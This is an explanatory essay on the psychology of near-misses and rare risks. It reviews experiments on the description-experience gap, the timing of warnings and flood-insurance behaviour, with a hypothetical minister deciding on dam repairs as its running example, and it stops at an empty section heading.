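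Another problem with comparing resilient and vulnerable near-misses is that the descriptions can differ in facts as well as tone. Suppose a family is told that the last hurricane left their house standing but tore the roof off the house next door. The detail about the neighbor's roof tells them something about the strength of the wind, and perhaps about local roofs, so they have a reason to take more care. Such extra facts could explain part of the difference between the groups in the 2015 experiment. The cleanest test would describe exactly the same facts in two ways, as the two sentences about the minister's dam do.

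On balance, the stated-odds experiments suggest fairly strongly that people sometimes relax more than the evidence justifies. They do not show how large the error is in ordinary life, where people rarely have a reliable estimate of the odds.

### Near-misses with money at stake

People may also act differently when they have something to lose than they do in studies about imagined houses and spacecraft. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) reports an experiment with real payments in which a near-miss gave no information about the danger. In a laboratory in Essen, Germany, 160 participants watched a wheel with 18 fields, one of them black. Anyone without insurance when the wheel stopped on the black field lost 18 units of experimental money. A near-loss was a stop on a field next to the black one. One of the 18 rounds counted for payment, and a loss in that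 round cost 14.40 euros.

Everyone knew that the chance of a loss was 1 in 18 on every spin, so the fair price of insurance was one unit both before and after a near-loss. Participants acted as buyers or sellers of insurance and named their prices before each spin. In two versions of the experiment, a random draw set the price, so people did best by stating what the insurance was worth to them. In another version, they traded with each other.

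When the price was random, near-losses did not significantly change what people would pay or accept. In the market, buyers raised their bids by about 0.26 units after a near-loss, compared with an average bid of about 2.2 units across the experiment. They became more careful, the reverse of what Dillon and Tinsley found. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that traders were guessing how others would react, but note that seeing other people's bids may also have had some influence.

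The experiment does not refute the earlier work. Only 16 people were buyers in the fully private version. In a regression, their bids fell by about 0.15 units after a near-loss, and the margin of error was wide enough to include a fall of nearly a fifth. More importantly, if people relax because they mistake luck for the strength of a system, they have less reason to relax after a near-loss at roulette, where there are no gates, walls or operators to credit.

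Where the wheel stops may also matter. In a gambling experiment by Wu and colleagues, people bet more cautiously after a near-loss if the wheel had stopped just before the losing field, and less cautiously if it had stopped just after. Most of the near-losses in Essen happened to be of the first kind. A wheel still moving slowly towards the losing field may feel like a disaster that almost happened, although Heinrich and colleagues call this reading of their results speculative.

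Other researchers have found results closer to those of Dillon and Tinsley. Heinrich and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Rosoff, Cui and John, which used imagined cyber-attacks and reported similar reactions to near-losses. They also cite field data, published in 1978 by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, which suggest that people who were lucky enough to escape flood damage later let their insurance lapse. These data record actual behavior, but they do not isolate its cause. A household may drop its policy after several dry years simply because the premiums look like wasted money.

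### Florida before and after Hurricane Dorian

In late August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to strike the east coast of Florida. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a telephone survey of 871 people in flood-prone areas during the five days when the storm threatened them. Dorian then turned away without making landfall in the state. Several months later, 255 of the same people answered a second survey, so the researchers could compare each person's views during the threat and after the near-miss.

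They asked people how worried they were about flooding, whether the chance of a flood was high enough to concern them, how likely a flood was in any year, and what the damage would cost to repair. All four measures were lower in the second survey, but only the fall in worry, from an average of 2.6 to 2.4, was statistically significant (p = 0.017).

People felt less worried, but their estimates of the probability did not clearly change, which fits the distinction between felt and statistical risk quite well. Similarly, while Dorian was approaching, worry and concern were greater when its winds were stronger, but estimates of the yearly chance of a flood hardly changed. During the threat, 80% of respondents put that chance at 1 in 100 or more, yet 54% thought the chance of a flood at home was too low to be concerned about.

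However, the survey has a serious weakness as a test of the near-miss effect, because the first interviews took place during an emergency. People would probably worry less about flooding once a hurricane had gone, even if they had drawn no conclusion about how safe their houses were. A survey from before Dorian formed would have shown whether worry had dropped below its usual level or just returned to it. Interviews with similar people whom the storm had never threatened would also have helped.

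The fall in worry was also small, and it was one of four comparisons. If the near-miss had changed nothing and the four measures were independent, there would still be about a 7% chance of at least one difference this statistically strong. Only 12% of those approached took part in the first survey, and respondents were older and more educated than residents of the coastal counties. Among respondents, 49% were 65 or older (against 24% of residents) and 62% had a degree (against 23%).

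In experiments reported in 2015, Dillon and Tinsley found that near-misses did not change people's willingness to take risks. In Florida, however, the average score for risk aversion fell from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale, a much clearer change than the fall in worry. de Wolf and colleagues think that people were unusually cautious during the emergency, which is plausible but could also explain the fall in worry. Their comparison also covers only feelings and beliefs, so it does not show whether the people whom Dorian spared were slower to evacuate from a later storm.

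### Messages that change how people see a near-miss

A well-chosen message might change how people interpret a near-miss. The second experiment in Dillon and Tinsley's 2015 paper tested whether messages about a hazard's risk could offset the influence of earlier near-misses. The rover experiments suggest this may be difficult, because a near-miss influenced people even though they had the failure data in front of them. After the 2011 studies, the researchers advised that people may need explicit teaching to counteract their gut feelings, and that the figures and the story accompanying them both matter.

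Research on organizations gives more direct evidence that messages can help. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, ran three studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Participants examined near-misses more critically when subtle prompts encouraged them to feel accountable, to see the project as significant or to be averse to risk.

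Prompts to be more critical are useful only if they lower people's ratings of near-misses more than their ratings of sound successes. A message that makes people averse to risk might lower their opinion of every project, including the ones that went well for good reasons, and an organization that investigated everything would soon run short of investigators. How long the effect lasts would also matter, since a manager who reads a reminder every week for three years may stop noticing it.

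A study of NASA's safety climate, described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that people recognized near-misses more often when the organization stressed a project's significance and its leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, one of the researchers, concludes that effective leadership can change the tendency to give more weight to what happened than to what could have happened. Leaders who stress safety may also do other things, such as hiring careful engineers, so the emphasis on safety may not explain the whole difference.

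Of the people tested in these experiments, NASA managers and contractors are probably the most similar to public officials, because they manage hazardous projects as part of their job. But a minister usually has advisers and months to decide, answers to voters, and spends public money on protecting other people. Those conditions could weaken or strengthen the near-miss effect, and none of the experiments tested ministers.

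### What airlines learn from close calls

Tinsley observes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near-misses in which luck kept things from going badly wrong. Studying only disasters can't show how often organizations ignore such warnings, because it leaves out the organizations that fixed the fault. Airline records allow a better test because they include incidents that didn't lead to disaster.

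Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, they found that airlines learned from near-misses when the incident belonged to a category that the industry recognized and that was known to have caused accidents. Airlines did not get the same benefit from near-misses that fitted no recognized category, or one that nobody considered especially dangerous.

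This evidence covers the conduct of real organizations over 18 years, and it complicates the simpler claim that people treat near-misses as successes, because airlines evidently do respond to some of them. The difference between the categories is more informative than an overall fall in accidents would be. An airline that has had an unlucky run of incidents will probably do better afterwards whether or not it learns anything, but that should be true of obscure incidents as well as familiar ones. Pressure from regulators could still explain the difference, because they may demand repairs after incidents of a kind that has killed people and pay less attention to the rest.

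The airline results also cover a wider range of events than the laboratory studies. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which Georgetown University quotes, includes any occurrence short of an accident that affected or could have affected safety. In some of these, a trained crew or a warning system will have prevented an accident, and an airline can learn from those events without having to recognize that it was lucky.

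The researchers' example of a missed warning is Southwest Airlines Flight 1455. On 5 March 2000, the Boeing 737 landed at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach that pilots call a "slam dunk". It went through a 14-foot metal blast fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. Pilots had used such approaches before without trouble, even though the runway was relatively short for a 737. Each of those landings had looked like a success, but with a little more speed, some of them might also have overrun the runway.

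Even with good records, it can be hard to say what a close call means. A month of surveillance at four American airports found no collisions between aircraft on the taxiways, but two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times. Atlanta had 21 of these close calls, Kennedy airport in New York 8, Minneapolis-St. Paul 6 and Memphis 5. Madsen and his co-authors ask whether Atlanta's figures reflect greater danger or greater skill at moving aircraft close together.

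Comparisons of near-misses depend on what the counts are divided by. According to Georgetown University's account, near-collisions happened 31% more often at Atlanta than at Minneapolis-St. Paul, but its counts work out to about 8 per 100,000 aircraft interactions at Atlanta and 9 at Minneapolis-St. Paul. Memphis had the fewest incidents but by far the highest rate, at about 30 per 100,000. Even these rates are not enough to judge danger or skill. That would require estimating how likely each incident was to have escalated, as nuclear regulators do.

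The airlines' second condition is hard to meet for anyone preparing for a rare catastrophe. An airline can know that a type of incident is dangerous because the industry has had accidents of that type. A ministry preparing for a disaster without precedent has no such accidents to refer to. The study did not examine whether governments learn the way airlines do, but if they do, they would be least likely to learn from the near-misses that matter most to them.

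## Why people who learn from experience underweight rare events

In most of her ten years, the dam held without a near-miss for the minister to interpret. Psychologists have studied the effect of uneventful periods like these using gambles for small sums. They find that people who learn the odds by watching results usually give a rare outcome less weight than people who read the odds in advance, a difference called the description-experience gap.

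Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), illustrate this underweighting with a vaccine. Parents who look up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure follow the vaccine. The doctor and the parents may therefore disagree about whether to vaccinate, even though they accept the same figure.

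### Learning the odds by pressing buttons

Hertwig and colleagues offered pairs of gambles to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read a description of each option, including the odds. The other half learned about the options through the sampling method. They saw two buttons on a screen, one for each option, and every press showed a result drawn at random from that option. Presses cost nothing and paid nothing, and students could try either button as often as they liked. When they felt ready, they chose one option to play for real money, at two cents a point.

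In one pair, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the 25 students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble. Of the 25 who learned from the buttons, 72% did. Three other pairs also set a gamble against a sure amount:

| The choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after pressing buttons |
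|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

In every row, the students who pressed buttons tended to choose the option that would be better if the gamble's less likely result never happened. For example, they took the 10% risk of a large loss but passed up the 10% chance of a large win. Experience did not simply make people bolder, since it raised the share who gambled in two rows and lowered it in the other two.

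The table does not show which group was mistaken. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people who read the odds give small probabilities too much weight, which could explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. The gap could therefore come from the readers overreacting as well as the button-pressers underreacting. Both gambles had an expected loss of 3.2 points. The readers did better on average in the first row, where more of them avoided the gamble, but worse in the second, where more of them took it.

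Other researchers use a feedback method, in which people choose repeatedly and every choice counts towards their pay. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) used this method in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* to compare people with language models. They recruited 110 people online, and each made 100 choices in one of four tasks. They did not tell participants the odds, but after each choice showed them what they had earned and what the other option would have paid.

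In one task, the safe option always paid nothing. The risky option paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points the rest of the time, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People chose the risky option in 71% of rounds. In a second task with the signs reversed, the risky option lost 1 point 90% of the time and won 10 points the rest of the time, for an average gain of 0.1 points. People chose it in only 28% of rounds.

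The first of these tasks closely resembles the minister's budget decision. She saves some money each year she postpones the repairs, until the year the dam fails.

### The size of the gap

Groups of 25 students are small, but many other researchers have repeated the sampling experiment. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. Choices consistent with underweighting rare events were 9.7 percentage points more common among people who learned the odds by sampling than among people who read them. A second measure, based on how often prospect theory predicted the choice, gave a gap of 13.4 points.

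The average combines two kinds of problem with very different gaps. The gap was about 20 points when one option was a sure thing. When both options were risky, it nearly vanished on the first measure and shrank considerably on the second. The overall average is much lower than 20 because only 28% of the choices included a sure option. Two studies supplied more than half of the choices between two risky options, so the result for those choices depends heavily on how those two teams designed their gambles.

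The larger figure seems more relevant to public safety, because a minister deciding whether to pay for repairs must choose between a nearly certain cost and a gamble on a rare loss. The match is imperfect, because repairs reduce the risk of failure without removing it.

Wulff and colleagues also found that, when there was a sure option, the gap grew as the rare event became rarer. That trend may not hold for events with a yearly probability of 0.1%. The rarest outcome that Hertwig and colleagues used had a probability of 2.5%, and the same experiment can't be run with real catastrophes such as reactor meltdowns.

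### Small samples that miss the event

People who learn from experience underweight rare events partly because they stop looking too soon. If an outcome has a 5% chance on each draw, about 60% of people who draw ten times will never see it (0.95¹⁰), about 32% will see it once, and about 9% will see it more than once.

Small samples are accurate on average. If a large crowd of people each drew ten times, the event would make up 5% of all their results. But no one person can see a rate of 5% in ten draws. Three in five would never see the event, and the rest would see it in at least 10% of their draws, which is too often. If everyone acts on what they have seen, most people will therefore act as though the event were impossible.

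People in the sampling experiments made a median of 20 draws across both options, and 14 when one option was a sure thing. In 36% of trials, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes, though they could have kept drawing and lost only time.

The Haifa students' choices depended heavily on which outcomes they happened to see. For the gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points, Hertwig and colleagues separated the students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied from those who saw it at least that often. All 12 students in the first group took the gamble. Students typically drew about seven times from each option, so seeing the loss less often than expected usually meant never seeing it. To most of the 12, the choice must have looked like one between losing 3 points and losing nothing.

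Of the 13 students who saw the loss at least as often as expected, 6 (46%) took the gamble, not far above the 36% among students who read the odds. At one loss in seven draws, or 14%, the gamble would lose 4.6 points on average. It is a little surprising that nearly half of this group took it, although 13 people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

### Recent results and a few remembered ones

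People may also underweight a rare event they have seen if it happened some time ago. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half, and predicted the student's choice from the average result in each half. The earlier half predicted 59% of choices correctly and the later half 75%. Such a recency effect leads people to underweight rare events, because the last few results probably do not include one.

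Later experiments gave mixed results. Wulff and colleagues found that, across these experiments, recency appeared only when people decided for themselves when to stop drawing, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. One possible reason is that people stop when the latest results seem to show which option is better, which would link their choice to those results even if they remembered the earlier ones perfectly.

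A person might also remember the whole history but consult only a few cases from it. *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winning models in two competitions to predict choices in feedback experiments assumed people rely on a small set of past experiences.

Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment shows how this could work. Say a person recalls three earlier rounds at random before each choice and picks whichever option did better in them. If large losses make up 10% of rounds, all three will be free of them with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and the person will take the gamble. In the reversed task, the person will take it only if at least one of the three rounds contains the large win, which has a 27% chance. The actual shares were 71% and 28%. Two matching numbers do not prove that people think this way, and other rules might fit equally well. But the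 example shows that people with a long and complete record can still choose as if they had seen only a few rounds.

De Palma and colleagues describe a related habit called tallying. Some people switch back and forth between the buttons and count which one does better in more rounds, ignoring the size of the difference. By that count, postponing the dam repairs does better in 98 years out of 100.

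### The dispute over the cause

Hertwig and colleagues concluded that psychologists need separate theories of risky choice for people who read the odds and people who learn them from experience. Fox and Hadar (2006) replied in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* that one theory is enough once researchers account for the outcomes each person saw.

In one experiment, students chose between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points and a 25% chance of winning 3 points. Among those who read the odds, 64% preferred the larger prize, compared with 12% of those who learned only by pressing buttons. If 100 people drew eight times from each button, about 82 would see only zeros from the first, and about 73 of them would also see at least one win from the second. Those 73 would be comparing a button that had never won with one that had, so their preference for the second wouldn't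 show how they weigh a 2.5% chance, because they wouldn't know it existed.

Fox and Hadar then repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely followed what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory correctly predicted 63% of choices when the researchers applied it to the students' own estimates, compared with 40% when they applied it to the true odds.

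This is good evidence that missed events explain much of the gap, but weaker evidence that they explain all of it, since a rule that chose between the options by tossing a coin would be right half the time. The students' estimates were also off by about six percentage points on average, which hardly matters when the true chance is 50% but is larger than the chance itself when it is 5%.

Some researchers have tried to remove sampling error, such as by making people draw until they have seen every outcome in its true proportion. In the experiments that Wulff and colleagues review, the remaining gap averaged 14.8 points and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. Most choices in experiments with a fixed number of draws included a sure option, so 20 points is a fairer comparison for that average than 9.7. Wulff and colleagues also looked for people who had happened to see nearly the true frequencies. A gap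 remained in five of the six problems with enough such cases, although such cases made up less than 2% of the trials.

The most careful attempt to separate the causes is an experiment at the University of Nottingham. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, divided 198 people into five groups and asked them to value gambles based on decks of coloured cards. One group read the odds. A second turned over all 40 cards in the deck, knew it was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen while deciding. A third did the same without the record. A fourth had the record but did not know the 40 cards were the whole deck. The fifth saw only 18 cards, too few to match the true odds exactly.

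Overall, people who turned over cards were 9.35 points less likely to choose as if they overweighted the rare event, very close to the average in the meta-analysis. Cubitt and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, and only a sample in which the rare card appeared less often than it should had a significant effect on its own. They also fitted a model that separates how people value money from how they weigh probabilities. People who saw the whole deck generally overweighted rare events, as readers of the odds did. A sample with too few rare cards offset this tendency and made people's choices look roughly accurate.

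If that is the whole explanation, the minister weighs her record correctly, but the record is too short. She could fix this by studying the records of hundreds of similar dams, and would then probably react to the chance of failure at least as strongly as the odds justify.

The Nottingham results do not rule out other causes, however. Every change moved choices in the expected direction, even where the effect was not significant. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In the fitted model, people who no longer had the on-screen record gave significantly less weight to a 2.5% chance of winning than people who read the odds. Cubitt and colleagues treat this as a sign that memory, or people's awareness that their memory is poor, may play some part.

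The experiment also left out several conditions that matter to an official. All the gambles were for gains, so it did not test a rare loss. The researchers fixed the number of draws, and Wulff and colleagues found no recency effect under that condition. People knew the possible prizes when they chose, even if they had never drawn the winning card.

The results of feedback experiments are harder to explain by missed events alone. In 100 rounds, the people in Horowitz and Plonsky's first task would have seen the large loss about ten times, whichever option they chose. Some of the 71% comes from early rounds, before a loss had appeared, but probably not most of it. If people neglect events they have seen and could recall, giving the minister more records will not be enough. She might take the risk seriously on the day she reads the file and much less seriously a year later, so her staff would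 need to show her the full history each time she decides on the budget.

Another possible explanation is that people who learn from experience can be less sure of the odds. Wulff and colleagues note that someone who samples outcomes by pressing a button has only an estimate of the probability, whereas someone who reads a description has the exact figure. One loss in ten draws is compatible with a true risk of 2% or 35%, so people might reasonably treat a 10% frequency in such a sample differently from a stated 10%. Cubitt and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Abdellaoui and two co-authors in which people were less optimistic about winning when they had learned the odds by sampling, perhaps because they disliked not knowing them exactly.

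This probably isn't the main reason people underweight rare losses. People who dislike unclear odds should avoid a gamble that might cost them 32 points, yet the Haifa students took it twice as often when they had to discover the odds for themselves. In Nottingham, not telling participants that the 40 cards were the whole deck made little difference. If confidence does matter, though, the minister would need to know both her engineers' 2% figure and how much evidence supports it.

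Missed events seem to be the largest and best-supported cause of this underweighting. The evidence that memory also contributes is reasonably good in feedback experiments but thin in the Nottingham data.

### After a disaster

The same reliance on small samples can make people overreact. Suppose a town has a 5% chance of flooding each year and its residents judge the danger by the last ten years. Usually those years contain no flood, and the residents think they are safe. After a flood, the rate in their sample is at least 10%, double the true rate, and it stays that high until the flood is more than ten years old. If the residents also gave more weight to recent years, they would react more strongly at first and their concern would fade faster.

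People are not always most cautious right after a loss, though. In 2015 Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev described a "wavy recency effect", which Horowitz and Plonsky also found in their human participants. People's sensitivity to a rare event falls after it happens and is usually lowest about three rounds later. It then rises to a peak some 12 to 15 rounds after the event before fading again. When the rare event was a large loss, people took the gamble most often exactly three rounds after seeing it. They may have felt at first that another loss was unlikely so soon, and later that one was due.

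The finding suggests that concern need not decline smoothly from the day of a disaster, but its implications for real disasters are unclear. The participants took an average of 4.6 minutes to make 100 choices, so 15 rounds lasted about 40 seconds. We can't use that timing to predict how many years after a flood a government will be most complacent.

Flood insurance purchases in the United States can show how concern fades over years. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched flood insurance records with 643 floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy a policy, and the price, set by the federal government, barely changes after a flood. A rise in purchases therefore probably means that people think floods are more likely than they did before, although insurance companies earn money on each policy and may also advertise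 more when a flood is in the news.

The share of homeowners with insurance rose immediately in flooded communities. The increase peaked at 9%, then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. When another flood struck the same community, the share rose and fell again.

A resident who used the full record would have behaved differently. If two similar towns each had five floods in the past 50 years and only one floods this year, its annual flood rate becomes 6/51 and the other's 5/51, a difference of about 2 percentage points. After nine more years without a flood in either town, the rates are 6/60 and 5/60, still 1.7 points apart. Most of the flood's effect should therefore have lasted, but in Gallagher's data it did not. He also tested a more detailed model in which homeowners learn from 50 years of floods, and it could not reproduce the pattern either.

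Gallagher cannot say how much of the decline is due to forgetting, because people also move, and a new arrival may not know about a flood eight years earlier. Purchases returned to normal faster in communities that were gaining people than in those that were losing them, which suggests that newcomers account for part of the decline. For a government department, where staff also leave, the distinction between forgetting and turnover may matter less than it seems.

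The age of the evidence also appears to matter. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Gallagher (2014) compares his results with an earlier study of a cluster of cancer cases, in which people's beliefs did fit a model of learning from all the evidence. Those cases occurred within three years, whereas a town's floods are spread over decades. Homeowners seemed less able to use the older information, even though detailed flood maps summarised it.

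### An official whose sample contains no catastrophe

Officials responsible for preventing a rare catastrophe have usually never seen one. In the sampling experiments, people never saw one of the possible outcomes in about a third of the trials. The minister's dam, with a 2% chance of failing each year, will go ten years without a failure 82% of the time. Not encountering the rare event is the main cause of the gap in the laboratory, and it is even more common in office, whatever officials should infer from such a record.

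Part of the dispute over causes matters less for a minister with no failure in her record, because she has none to forget or to underweight for having happened long ago. The two sides also predict much the same thing if she takes her probability from that record. Under prospect theory, people overweight small probabilities but give no weight to an event with a probability of zero. She might therefore overreact to a 2% risk that she fully believed in and ignore one that she had rounded down to zero.

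Unlike the Haifa students who never drew the loss of 32 points, she at least knows that the rare outcome, a dam failure, is possible. According to de Palma and colleagues, naming every possible outcome reduces underweighting in sampling experiments, though perhaps not when people choose repeatedly and see the results of both options. Her work is more like the second case, since each year she sets a budget and sees that the dam has held. Knowing that a failure is possible may therefore do less than one would hope to keep her from underweighting it.

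She also can't collect more evidence at will, because each new result takes a year. She can look at what has happened elsewhere, but second-hand experience seems to count for less. In Gallagher's data, insurance purchases also rose in communities that had escaped a flood but shared a television market with a flooded one. The increase was a third as large as in the flooded communities and lasted six years. It did not depend on whether the two places had similar flood histories, so people were not considering how much the distant flood revealed about their own risk.

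If a catastrophe has never happened anywhere, an official can't learn from a neighbour's experience of it, so she has to rely on a forecast to decide how much weight to give the danger.

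## Warnings that arrive after a long safe record

Forecasts often reach officials who are already used to running the risk. Suppose the engineers first told the minister about the 2% risk in her tenth year, after she had postponed repairs nine times without harm. By Bayes's theorem, her estimate should be the same as if she had heard the forecast before the nine safe years. In most experiments on the question, however, people take more risks if the warning comes after the safe record.

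### Warnings before and after safe experience

In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) paid students to choose between two buttons 100 times. The safe button always paid 10 cents. The risky button paid 13 cents, but each press had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $15 instead. Before their first choice, half the students read a warning that gave the size and odds of the loss. The other half read it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true from the start.

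In the last 50 rounds, both groups had the same warning and the same amount of practice, but the group that heard late took more risks:

| What people saw after each choice | Participants | Risky choices if warned at the start | Risky choices if warned after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own result | 62 | 44% | about 63% |
| The results of both buttons | 67 | 53% | 80% |
| The results of both buttons, with any $15 loss held back until the end | 46 | 46% | 71% |

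The first difference is only marginally significant, but the other two are clearer. In the first two experiments, the researchers left out the few people who saw the $15 loss. That could distort the comparison, because frequent users of the risky button were more likely to see the loss. In the third experiment, nobody saw a loss until the end, so the researchers could include everyone.

The late warning had some effect. In the first experiment, the students who received it had chosen the risky button 84% of the time before they read it.

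It is harder to say which group chose badly. Fifty presses of the risky button earned an extra $1.50 and carried about a 5% chance of losing $15, so the risky button was slightly better on average. If people made a mistake, it was letting 50 safe rounds influence them once they knew the exact odds. Barron and colleagues think the early group's choices were closer to what people really want, because only about a quarter of another 50 people chose the risky button after reading a full description of both. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since people who only read the odds tend to give rare losses too much weight.

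Part of the difference came from habit. Students tended to repeat their recent choices, and the late group had spent 50 rounds pressing the risky button. Barron and colleagues estimate that this habit explains 10% to 30% of the gap and that its effect fades quickly. They attribute the rest to people giving a warning more weight when it comes first.

In a fourth experiment, 60 people watched the buttons' results for the first 50 rounds without making any choices. The timing of the warning then made no significant difference, and even people warned at the start later chose the risky button 77% of the time. An early warning seems to help only if people have choices to make soon after they receive it. A minister who read the forecast on her first day but had no repairs to approve until several safe years later might behave much like one who had just read it.

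Prescriptions for cisapride, a stomach drug, followed a similar pattern. After American regulators ordered a prominent warning about its dangers, use fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among existing ones. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are only suggestive. An existing patient who has taken a drug safely has learned something about how her own body responds to it, while the students could learn nothing comparable from a button with known odds.

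Later experiments on timing mostly agree, with some exceptions. In three experiments with 1,037 people, *Better early than never* found that descriptions had more influence before experience than after it. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey (2021), in *Timing of descriptions shapes experience‐based risky choice*, also found that descriptions had less effect after long experience, but the pattern reversed when people could see what the other option would have paid. That is hard to reconcile with the second and third rows of the table. An earlier conference abstract, *What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience*, reports that the amount of prior experience made no difference. On balance, warning early seems better, but the size of the advantage probably depends on details that nobody has yet established.

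### When the odds stay in view

Officials usually still have the forecast as each year adds another result, but knowing the odds does not seem to prevent those results from dominating people's decisions. In an experiment that Erev describes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 shekel for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. Before they saw any results, 49% took the gamble. After five rounds of feedback, 65% did, though the odds were the same. *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice* similarly found that people who knew the odds gave small probabilities less weight if they also saw the result of each choice.

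In seven experiments with 540 people, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, found that feedback increased risk-taking without improving choices. When people were told in advance that they would see the results, the increase usually appeared on their first choice, before they had any safe rounds to learn from, so learning does not seem to fully explain it. The researchers suggest that people gamble partly out of curiosity and partly because they expect to regret a safe choice if the gamble turns out well.

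The minister may feel the same sort of regret. If she pays for repairs and the winter is mild, everyone will see that the old gates would have held. She could anticipate that regret in her first budget, before a safe record has made her complacent. It is uncertain how far the result applies to rare disasters, because the rarest outcome in the six main experiments had a 10% chance, and all six involved gains. A seventh, which included losses, had only 30 participants.

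Showing the minister what happens at hundreds of other dams may not correct for a short personal record, as *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015) suggests. In the study, 89 students saw a screen with two areas of 130 buttons each, and every press cost money. In the risky area a press usually cost 1 penny but had a 1 in 200 chance of costing 200. In the safe area it usually cost 2 pennies, with the same chance of costing 8. The average cost was about the same in both areas, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout.

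Some students saw only their own results. Others also saw a summary, every second round, of what all 130 buttons in each area had just paid. Those who saw the summaries chose the risky area 34% more often. Yet about 48% of the summaries would have contained at least one loss of 200 pennies (1 − 0.995¹³⁰), so these students saw far more disasters than they could have encountered on their own.

Yechiam and colleagues think people respond to how often an option does better and give too little attention to how much is at stake. In a typical summary, at least 129 of the 130 risky buttons had done better than the safe ones. Students became slightly more careful just after a summary that included a large loss, but two large losses had no more effect than one. When the risky area instead produced small losses half the time, summaries made no difference.

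Two further experiments found effects in the same direction, including one in which the risky area was about 25% worse on average. The overall effect in each was only marginally significant, so the finding is less secure than the first experiment suggests. If it holds for officials, an annual table showing that 499 of 500 dams survived the year could reassure the minister even though one failed. A figure that combines frequency and harm, such as the average yearly loss per dam, would serve her better.

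Warnings can also draw people's attention to a risk they would not otherwise have considered taking. *Warning* (2026) reports experiments on risky clicks, danger zones and misinformation in which informative warnings backfired in such cases. This seems a smaller problem for the minister, who has to decide about the dam anyway.

### Weber on climate change

Hertwig and Wulff, in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, think experience can explain why the same public ignores one danger and reacts strongly to another. South Koreans have lived through decades of North Korean missile tests and mostly carry on as usual. They nevertheless responded quickly to COVID-19, perhaps because an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, had disrupted the country in 2015. (There is also a simpler explanation, which is that an ordinary person can do something about a virus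 and very little about a missile.)

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber argued that people take precautions when they are worried. They worry because of personal experience, or because a hazard has frightening qualities, such as being new, uncontrollable or dreadful. A calculated probability does not by itself worry them. In 2006 few people had noticed serious harm from climate change where they lived. They knew about it mainly from statistical forecasts about a distant future, so they could accept what scientists told them without feeling alarmed. Weber suggested making the consequences more vivid, but warned that people have a limited capacity for worry and may stop after a single protective step.

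Her argument relies on more than the button experiments. People who only read about a rare loss usually give it too much weight, which would predict too much concern about climate change. Forecasters also regard much of the harm as likely and gradual, unlike a 1 in 1,000 loss. The argument therefore also depends on the claim about worry, and on climate forecasts being particularly unalarming descriptions. Many people fear nuclear accidents without having lived through one, so inexperience alone does not keep people calm.

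Weber's account would be weakened if experiencing a harm did not increase concern about it. Lorraine Whitmarsh tested something close to this in *Are flood victims more concerned about climate change than other people?* (2008), a study in southern England, and found that flood victims differed very little from others in their views on climate change. Weber could reply that the victims did not connect their flood with climate change, and so did not think they had experienced it. That reply is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because people who already worry about the climate are more likely to make the connection.

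Her argument would also be weaker if worried people did no more than others, or if something else explained inaction better. Political loyalty is a strong rival explanation in the United States, where supporters of the two main parties differ greatly in their concern despite living through much the same weather. Governments also have a reason to wait even when ministers are thoroughly alarmed, because each pays the full cost of its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with the world.

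### How a good forecaster comes to look unreliable

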